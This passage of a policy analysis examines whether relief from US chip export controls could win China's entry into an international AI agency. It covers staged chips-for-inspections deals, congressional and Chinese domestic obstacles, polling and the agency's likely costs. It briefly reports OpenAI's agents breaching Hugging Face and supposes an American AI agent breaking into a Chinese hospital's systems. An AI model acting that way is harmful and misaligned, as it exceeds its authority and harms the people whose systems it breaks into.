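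Other states could still improve the odds of equal treatment when the agency begins, because the sponsors would need help from those states' customs officers and cloud companies, as well as their incident reports. They could join for ten years and renew only if American and Chinese models had gone through the same tests as everyone else's. The NPT's members had a similar chance until 1995, when they made the treaty permanent without securing binding disarmament steps in return.

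## Could relief from chip export controls buy China's participation?

China wants more computing power than Washington will let it have, so relief from American chip controls is an obvious incentive for it to join an agency. Relief could probably persuade China to join, and perhaps to allow inspection of the data centres where the chips go. It is less likely to persuade China to accept limits on training, because those limits would leave it with less use for the chips. And since 2025 China has been getting some relief in return for money and minerals, which it can give up more easily than secrecy.

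### How the controls have changed

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*.

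A year later BIS tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell to China. In December 2024 BIS extended the restrictions to more chipmaking equipment and over 140 more organisations. The aim, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, was to limit China's ability to "indigenize" production.

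Trump's second administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that officials presented the July decision as a bargaining chip with China, and that the decision implicitly acknowledged China's leverage over raw materials. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the US government 15% of their Chinese revenues in return for export licences, according to UnHerd. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, for a 25% share. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) warned that these sales would strengthen China's military and put the whole system of export controls at risk.

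Chinese companies had meanwhile found that they could rent access to chips they could not buy. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not clearly cover renting time on a chip in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes demand for the chips falling in China and rising in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

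On 16 November 2026, BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Twelve million units is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take just under six weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, so even the amount that needs no licence is useful.

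Data centres that already rented out more than this had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. American companies are largely exempt in the first five countries.

### What China may buy now

The most powerful chips that China can buy legally are the H200 and its equivalents. The terms are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS decides each application for chips below 21,000 TPP (an H200 has about 15,800) and below a set memory speed, and the exporter has to show that:

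- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to American customers
- the sale will not delay any American order
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users
- the sale does not break the controls on military users and uses

BIS presumes that it will refuse chips more powerful than the H200, as well as H200s that reach China through another country. Bessent confirmed after the Shenzhen summit that the H200 was still the limit, according to AsiaOne. Trump suggested to Fox News that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

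None of these conditions concerns AI safety. A buyer could train a very capable model on licensed H200s without testing it for dangerous abilities or telling anyone about it. But the exporter already has to answer questions about the buyer's data centre, and BIS could add a condition that the agency's inspectors may visit it.

### Exchanging chips for inspections

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would reward compliance with the best chips. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has suggested a more direct trade, in which Washington would consider loosening the controls in return for an AI safety pact. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him calling the controls "an act of aggression" and saying that China built powerful AI despite them.

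The order of steps would matter as much as it did in 1946, when neither Washington nor Moscow would go first on atomic energy. Under a staged version, each release of computing power would follow a step that inspectors had confirmed:

| Stage | China's confirmed step | What Washington then allows | Who loses most if the deal ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares its large data centres, and inspectors count the chips | Renting chips in Malaysia and elsewhere | China, which cannot take back the list |
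| 2 | Admits regular inspections at sites that will receive new chips | More H200s, sent only to those sites | The United States, which cannot recall them |
| 3 | Keeps to a training cap for a year, as American companies do | Newer chips, sent to the same sites | The United States, although China has also lost a year of larger runs |
| 4 | Keeps to the cap for several more years | Some chipmaking equipment | The United States, because China then needs fewer American chips |

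Relief should start with rented chips because they are the easiest form to withdraw. The chips never enter China, and an operator in Malaysia could cut off a Chinese customer in an afternoon. Access to them is also valuable to China. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

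Shipping the chips in small batches limits how many the United States loses control of if China later breaks the deal. Suppose the United States intends to sell a million H200s and ships 100,000 after each successful round of inspections. If China then expels the inspectors, the United States loses control of only the chips already delivered, rather than the full million it would lose if it had shipped them all at once. China will also have had to keep its side of the deal to get those chips.

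A staged deal is harder to sustain at the end, because once the last shipment has arrived, China has no more deliveries to lose by cheating. Washington would therefore hesitate to send that shipment, and China would hesitate to take the step required to receive it. Chips go out of date within a few years, so the United States could avoid ever reaching a last shipment by continuing to offer each new generation.

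### Would China expect Washington to keep selling?

Some invented numbers show why a steady American policy matters. Suppose a year's supply of American chips is worth 2 to China, and its obligations to the agency cost it 1. If China cheats, it gets the chips for that year without the cost, but inspectors find out and Washington never sells to it again. Cheating is therefore worth 2. Complying is worth 1 a year for as long as the sales go on. If w is the chance each year that they continue into the next, complying is worth

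1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w)

This exceeds 2 only if w is above 50%. In general, w must exceed the cost of the obligations divided by the value of the chips.

Beijing has little reason to put w that high. The United States reversed its H20 policy twice in 2025, and the November rule came less than a year after Trump approved the H200. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial". *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that BIS now holds that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although companies had thought it was allowed. A Chinese negotiator would want to know whether BIS could later treat licensed H200 sales as violations in the same way.

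A court could also strike down the rental restrictions, which could give China the first stage of relief without a deal. BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and it supported a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS appears to claim that authority in the new rule without the bill.

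### Chips and the machines that make them

Inspectors can count finished chips, which have serial numbers, sit in racks and eventually fail. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the US government could put these methods in place within about a year, and that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement on AI.

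These checks would have to come before large sales, because the current controls provide very little checking. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the controls depend on somebody being able to verify a chip's use after the sale, notice if it is diverted through a third country, and stop a banned customer from renting an equivalent, but don't provide any of these abilities themselves. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that their chips stay where the licence allows.

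Selling gradually would give Washington much less control over chipmaking equipment than over chips. A shipment of 100,000 chips adds only that many to China's stock, while a production line that makes 100,000 a year adds a million over ten years. No American exporter would have the serial numbers of the chips made on that line. Inspectors could watch the factory, but only as long as Beijing let them stay. Washington would keep some leverage through spare parts and servicing, but that leverage would weaken as Chinese engineers learned to do without them.

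Supplying chipmaking equipment also makes later chip shipments less valuable to China. If the equipment let China make chips good enough to reduce the value of a year's American supply from 2 to 1.25, China would comply only if it thought w was above 80%. If the value fell to 1, the chips would no more than offset the burden of China's obligations, and it would gain nothing from the deal.

Beijing would probably ask for help with its own production anyway. In the August 2025 trade talks, it reportedly pressed for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip (RANE, 2025). Chinese chipmakers need this memory to build competitive products. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reports an insider's warning that relief would be a gift to Huawei, which designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Washington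 would rather sell finished chips, which keep China dependent. That dependence makes them the safest relief for Washington to offer, but also makes them less attractive to Beijing.

### Is the leverage real?

Beijing wants relief from chip export controls. Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, recalls that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips.

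The Chinese government objected just as strongly to the November 2026 rule. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*), and the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

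China's shortage of computing power also looks real. McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top laboratories had openly described their shortage of compute, and that some doubted they would ever catch up. Both men are former American officials who distrust Chinese intentions, but Chinese developers have little reason to exaggerate this weakness in public.

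Beijing's complaints show that it wants the controls lifted, but not that it would admit inspectors in exchange. China's purchases suggest that it would not. Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. FDD reported at the time of Trump's decision that Chinese authorities would limit purchases and exclude the American chips from domestic subsidies. If Beijing turns down H200s that it can simply buy, it is unlikely to open Horinger to inspectors to get more of them.

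Chinese companies may, however, have ordered few H200s simply because until November they could rent better chips in Malaysia, without the H200's conditions or any pressure from Beijing to buy from Huawei. Orders in the first half of 2027 will be a better test of American leverage. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips and still don't buy H200s, that leverage is much smaller than Beijing's protests suggest.

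Losing American chips hurts the Chinese companies that train models and helps those that want to replace Nvidia. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by up to 6.5% and 6.8%, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Beijing has long favoured developing its own chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a policy from 2014, eight years before the first of these controls, to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030.

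Chatham House doubts that control over hardware will last, because smugglers evade it and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. But better algorithms also make each chip more valuable to its owner, which weakens the example.

### Minerals are a cheaper way to pay

China could offer to relax its own export controls in return. It dominates the supply of rare earth magnets, and it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in radar, infrared lenses and ammunition. It suspended the ban after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan in October 2025. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals.

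China's ability to trade minerals for relief from chip controls is a serious obstacle to using that relief to secure its participation in an agency. Beijing can restart mineral exports with a signature and stop them again a week later, but it could never make secret again what inspections revealed. As long as mineral exports win some relief, China has strong reason to offer them instead of accepting inspections.

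The bargain was under strain before November. American officials complained that magnets were arriving more slowly than China had promised, and Washington then issued the chip rule. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire later that month, and the wider truce on 10 January 2027. If the two governments start using these controls against each other again, they will have more restrictions to bargain away, but probably less interest in an agency.

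Washington has also traded relief for other things. It takes a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue, and it approved the August 2025 sales at about the time that Trump extended the tariff truce. This weakens the argument that national security puts the controls beyond negotiation. Beijing can also see roughly what Washington wants in return for relief, which so far has not included any commitment on AI.

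### The case for keeping the controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for strong export controls since at least January 2025, when he wrote an essay about DeepSeek. He thought the world would have two leading AI powers if China could get millions of chips, and one if it could not. He feared that in a world with two, China might put more of its resources into military AI and take the lead. He regarded DeepSeek's lower costs as part of a normal trend, so he did not think its success meant the controls had failed.

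His company added a safety argument in a May 2026 policy memo. As Domino Theory summarises it, if Chinese models catch up, American and Chinese developers will both feel pressure to release products before checking them properly, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This matches the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which developers take less care when the lead is narrow. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from the policy it recommends.

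If Bessent was right in May that the two countries could talk because the United States was ahead, selling chips to China would reduce the lead that makes the United States willing to negotiate. His argument is plausible about the United States, but it also gives reason to doubt that China will negotiate while it is behind.

McGuire tries to explain why China might participate. He sees three options: loosen the controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster that frightens it, or apply "maximum pressure". He prefers pressure, and estimates that much tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. He argues that China would then feel threatened by American AI and want even modest limits on it. It would also keep its promises, for fear that Washington would use its better models to detect any cheating.

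The historical record only partly supports this. McGuire notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis. Within nine months of it, they signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban. The United States had far more nuclear weapons at the time, as his theory requires. But neither agreement limited the number of weapons, and the Soviet Union spent the following years catching up. China has likewise responded to its smaller nuclear arsenal by building more warheads and refusing to negotiate.

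Paul Triolo, a consultant at the DGA Group, makes the more immediate objection that pressure could end the talks. He wrote that Anthropic's memo does not explain how deeper safety cooperation would survive "sharper competitive denial". There is slight evidence against him from November, when Xi hosted Trump warmly three days after the rule came out and called for more coordination on AI safety. Beijing has given up nothing for that coordination so far, so it shows little about whether China would accept inspectors under pressure.

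### Why each side suspects a trap

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions helped weaken the Soviet Union.

Chips would partly ease this suspicion, because China would receive something besides a promise. But they could look like part of the trap if they kept China dependent on American suppliers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a press release that selling the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A Chinese planner might see that as a reason to buy from Huawei, particularly if American sales depended on the findings of foreign inspectors.

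Americans have a matching fear. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind, and Washington comes to regret the agreement. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under President Barack Obama. Washington might sell China a million chips in exchange for inspections, then find that the inspectors saw only the sites that received those chips.

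Limits on training would make the exchange even harder. Extra chips are most valuable to Beijing if it can use them to train larger models, which a cap would forbid. They would still be useful for answering users' questions, so a deal would work better if Washington sold chips suited mainly to that. Scher and Thiergart consider such chips but warn that developers could probably use existing versions for training as well. Manufacturers would have to redesign them before a sale could reassure Washington. Shared export controls would stop other countries from supplying a violator, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to prevent a member from abandoning them later.

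### Has anyone made the offer?

No American or Chinese official appears to have publicly offered chips, or asked for them, in return for a commitment on AI governance. Proposals for such a trade come from people outside government, such as Belfield and Mallaby. When Trump talked about selling Blackwell chips, he tied the sale to the chips' age, not to anything China might do. Beijing asks Washington to lift the controls because it considers them unfair, and has not suggested what it would agree to in return.

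Some experts want to keep chip exports out of the AI talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that leaving them to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" (TAG24). McGuire also wants chips off the agenda, but so that Washington can tighten the controls while the talks go on. Separate meetings are probably right for a hotline or an exchange of safety tests, which each side wants enough to agree on without further concessions. They would not lead to inspections of Chinese data centres unless Washington offered something other than relief from the chip controls.

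The two subjects are also hard to keep apart because Bessent handles both. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that he pushed the November rule through. He may have raised a trade in private, but in a public interview he described both the Shenzhen promise on military AI and Trump's "very firm line" on chips without making either depend on the other.

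## What at home pushes each government towards an agency or away from it?

American voters want slower and safer AI, and by November 2026 Trump had begun to talk about limits. But an agency that could overrule the US government would probably need approval and annual funding from a Congress that dislikes such bodies. In China, a few leaders could accept an agency without asking voters or an independent legislature, but they would have to let foreigners into places that Chinese law and habit keep closed.

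### Do frightening events move governments?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a scare that led to agreements, and the hotline of June 1963 looks like a direct result. During the crisis, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline, a teleprinter link between the two capitals, addressed the danger of such delays.

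The 1962 crisis explains less of the partial test ban that followed in August 1963. American, Soviet and British diplomats had been negotiating a ban since 1958, partly because voters feared radioactive fallout. They could not agree on how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets offered two or three. The crisis didn't settle that disagreement. The negotiators dropped inspections and banned only the tests that each country could detect from outside, so both superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

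The nuclear accident at Chernobyl had a similar effect in 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months after the accident, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted a convention that obliges them to report accidents whose radiation could cross borders. They did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and under it countries review each other's reports instead of admitting inspectors.

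So far, 2026 has gone much the same way. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI talks with China and that it hadn't seemed interested. He said this changed within weeks of the debut of Mythos, the Anthropic model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the newspaper that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted discussions about an emergency channel. This is fairly good evidence that the model helped cause the talks, because the policy changed soon after its debut and officials gave it as their reason. But Trump was about to visit Beijing anyway, and officials preparing for a summit look for things to announce.

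The two governments agreed in May to hold talks, and officials were discussing an incident channel before the Beijing summit, so the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July prompted neither. The breach may have made Bessent more eager to propose the channel formally in September. It did not obviously frighten Trump. That month he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and said of the fear that AI would take over, "The whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

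Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" in November has several possible causes. NPR's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he was under pressure from growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. His party had also just lost the midterm elections, and he had just met Xi, who had been calling for human control of AI since September. None of these events has yet led to a limit on what either country may train. The year's scares have firmly produced only a channel for warnings, which is less than the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1963.

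### What Congress would have to approve

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), but Democrats would almost certainly still need Republican votes for a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but rejected the test-ban treaty in between. In 2012 a UN convention on the rights of disabled people failed in the Senate with 61 votes for and 38 against. It drew on existing American law and would have changed very little in the United States, but opponents argued that a UN committee might interfere with how parents taught their children. Opponents of an AI agency that could halt work at an American company would have a much stronger argument.

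A president has two other routes. Congress can approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, which takes a simple majority in each house, although 41 senators can usually block a final vote. The United States joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) this way. A president can also make some commitments alone, as Barack Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, but the next president can drop them just as easily. Trump left that deal in 2018.

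The president might not have the authority to agree to a cap on training by himself. A 1961 law bars him from committing the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. A court might have to decide whether a commercial AI model counts as an armament. AI companies are willing to sue. Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports that a federal judge ruled against the administration's decision to bar Anthropic from government work.

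Even an agency that Congress had approved would depend on Congress's yearly spending decisions. Laws from the 1990s forbid American funding for any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, admitted Palestine in 2011, it immediately lost 22% of its budget over a question unrelated to its work. An AI agency inside the UN system could lose its American funding in the same way.

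Trump has also been withdrawing from many international bodies. He ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization on his first day back in office, and in January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations, including the UN's climate convention. He did not leave the IAEA, which mostly inspects other countries. This is some evidence that he would support an AI agency aimed at third parties, but hardly any that he would accept one that inspected American data centres such as xAI's Colossus 2.

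### How Washington disabled a court it had helped to create

The WTO, which opened in 1995, is the closest precedent for what the United States might do after a ruling against it. American negotiators had pushed hard for binding decisions on trade disputes, because under the previous system a country that lost a case could block the ruling. Under the new system, a ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, rejected it. The losing side could appeal to a standing body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case.

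The United States won most of the cases it brought, but it repeatedly lost cases over its duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices. American officials complained that the judges were inventing obligations and missing their deadlines. Some other members thought parts of this complaint were fair.

WTO members appoint appeal judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked a second term for one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal. The United States had disabled the court without leaving the WTO or breaking any rule on appointments.

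President Biden kept the block in place. In December 2022 WTO panels found that Trump's tariffs on steel and aluminium had broken the rules, and Biden's government appealed to the court that no longer had any judges, which put the rulings on hold indefinitely. Three administrations from both parties took part in the block, so a change of president would not remove the risk for an AI agency.

If the WTO's rules had let judges stay until someone replaced them, Washington would have had to take a more open and riskier step, such as refusing to comply. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar weakness, because either sponsor can block the appointment of a director-general. The European Union, China and several other WTO members were at least able to set up a substitute for appeals among themselves in 2020. An AI agency could not carry on in the same way without the United States, which has most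 of the world's AI compute.

### Trump for and against guardrails

In September Trump argued mainly that the United States already had enough safeguards. He told Fox News that the biggest ones were having very intelligent people in charge, and that in China "President Xi is the guardrail" (Yeni Şafak). On the morning of Xi's visit he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Los Angeles Times). The Department of Justice can prosecute a company after something has gone wrong, but it does not test models beforehand. Two days later Trump told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year, and that "they" wanted to stop its progress because of that lead (CBS News).

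Trump was more open to guardrails after the midterms. "I don't mind guardrails," he said in an interview with *60 Minutes*, as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express). He also said he was ready to work with Democrats on safeguards. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific summit that AI was "almost completely good" and that he opposed global regulation of it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The next day, when he announced the joint guardrails, he said superintelligence "may be too super" (NPR).

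These remarks are consistent if the guardrails are limits that he and Xi set and their own governments enforce. But he also wants to keep the American lead, and he claims it is at least a year long, which gives him little reason to think he needs a deal.

His advisers are divided over whether to regulate AI at all, and Bessent favours modest, voluntary measures, according to the Los Angeles Times. They also disagree about China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has supported selling it American chips, while Bessent takes a harder line (NPR). So although Bessent is the official most willing to talk to Beijing about safety, he is also one of the most reluctant to give it anything in return.

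Democrats will gain control of hearings, subpoenas and spending bills in January 2027. Some want far more than guardrails, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. A Democratic Congress could pay for testing and require companies to report incidents, but it could not make Trump negotiate the creation of an agency.

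### What companies and their employees ask for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him (Financial Express). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. A company can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, so they would probably want the government's approval. Of the three steps, only cooperation between countries needs an agreement with Beijing.

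OpenAI wants the United States to lead in setting international standards, without mandatory licences for developers. In May, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed an organisation that fits this position. Developers would not need the organisation's permission to start a training run. OpenAI would face the same rules as its Chinese competitors and still decide what to build.

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning that people could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. He wrote that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path" (VOA). Wang addressed his warning to researchers, and Ansari turned it into a demand on Congress.

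In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a narrower request in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked companies to let staff take safety concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts without punishment. This would help an agency a good deal, since whistleblowers are one of the few ways to find a hidden training run. But a company can withdraw a promise to its staff, so the protection would be stronger if governments wrote it into law.

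The leading American companies have thus made a deal with China somewhat easier for a president to defend politically, but none of these requests would give a foreign official the power to stop an American training run.

### Who decides in Beijing

Xi and the six other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, would decide whether China joined an agency. The national legislature ratifies treaties, but it does not reject what the leadership has agreed. Xi could therefore enter or abandon a deal quickly.

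Xi has already personally backed a different body, the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, he said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports. He would probably want any new agency to work with the Shanghai organization or grow out of it.

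Chinese leaders may also see less to fear, as their delegates suggested in Geneva in 2024. Scott Kennedy, an expert on China's economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe in "multiple races" and care mainly about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and other industries. If he is right, China would lose less than the United States from a cap on the largest training runs, but Beijing would also see less value in American restraint. Some Americans suspect that this focus on practical uses hides a programme to build more general AI. Inspections could test that suspicion, which is one reason for Washington to want them.

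China has guardrails on AI, despite Trump's claim that it has none. Since 2023 developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public, although many of the rules concern political content. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, has recently started requiring safety tests and protection against loss of control. They add that Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. DeepSeek is therefore used to oversight, but only by Chinese officials.

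These officials often lack the expertise to judge what they see. Lee and Hedlin explain that authority is split between the internet regulator and several ministries, while many of the best technical people work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. One of those institutes, Concordia, is developing a scheme with the company Z.ai that sorts models into green, yellow and red groups. Developers could publish green models freely, would release yellow ones in stages or only to approved researchers, and would hold back red ones until someone had reviewed them. If Beijing adopted something like this, the two governments could use it as a starting point for a rule on open-weight models.

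A think tank attached to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks. That would help the incident channel, since neither government has said what counts as an incident. The proposal's origin is also interesting because the ministry hunts foreign spies and would have a strong say in whether to admit inspectors.

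Beijing has accepted or refused outside investigators depending on what they wanted to see. It has accepted inspections of chemical plants for decades, but in July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan as part of research into the origins of Covid-19. It would probably treat a frontier AI laboratory more like the Wuhan laboratories, since an inspector might find something that embarrassed the Party. China has also treated an international tribunal much as the United States has treated the WTO. In 2016 the tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China, which had refused to take part, called the ruling null and void.

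Chinese law would need changes too. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and a 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage to cover more kinds of data. An engineer at Horinger would want a clear legal exemption before showing an inspector the site's records.

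### What the public would support

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but they also want to stay ahead of China. In an AP-NORC poll of American adults published in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted a month earlier, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). People who want both might well support a limit on both countries but oppose a pause by the United States alone.

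When Gallup asked about the choice more directly in 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Support for the rules was almost as high among Republicans as among Democrats.

Polls that mention an international body are also favourable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should decide how advanced AI develops, and international scientific organisations were among the top choices, ahead of AI companies. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its results need some caution. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, used the fairer method of giving people arguments for and against before asking their view. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that limits on the United States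 could help its enemies. Even so, 74% favoured a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons with an international agency to enforce it. That question was about weapons, and support might be lower for an agency that could switch off a popular chatbot.

Support would also depend on whether people believed that China was complying. In an older poll by the America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, 74% of respondents, including two thirds of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose to 33% after the pollsters raised the threat of Chinese leadership. But distrust of China does not always lead people to favour a race. In a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans reported by TIME, 50% wanted to use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, while 23% wanted to race ahead.

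No comparable Chinese poll on an AI treaty seems to exist. When the polling company Ipsos asked in 2024 whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, 83% of Chinese respondents said yes, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the general population, and people in China may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Even so, there is little sign of public pressure on Xi to slow AI down.

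Experts have had low expectations. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, but the two governments set up a formal dialogue four months later. Lee and Hedlin expect that it will take a long time to reach binding agreements that each side can verify.

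### What testing costs now and what an agency would cost

The main American testing body, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards (CAISI), has a budget of only $15 million a year. Lee and Hedlin compare this with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China has no equivalent specialised central body.

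An agency with inspectors would cost much more. If it kept ten inspectors at each of 40 large data centres, enough to have two on duty at all times, it would need 400 inspectors. At an invented cost of $250,000 each, they would cost $100 million a year. Another 150 technical specialists at $500,000 each would add $75 million, and computing and equipment might add $100 million. The total of $275 million is about 18 times CAISI's budget and three times the British institute's, but still less than the IAEA's regular budget of more than €400 million.

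If Washington paid half, it would give the agency about nine times what it spends on CAISI, its own testing centre. The sum is small next to the cost of a frontier data centre, but Congress would have to vote every year to fund an international body far more generously than the national one. CAISI's whole present budget would pay for 30 specialists at $500,000 each. Expanding it would be easier to defend and would also train people the agency could later hire.

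Money would not fill every gap. No federal law specifically requires American companies to tell the government about AI safety incidents, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress, according to Lee and Hedlin. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, US officials might first hear of it from the Chinese government.
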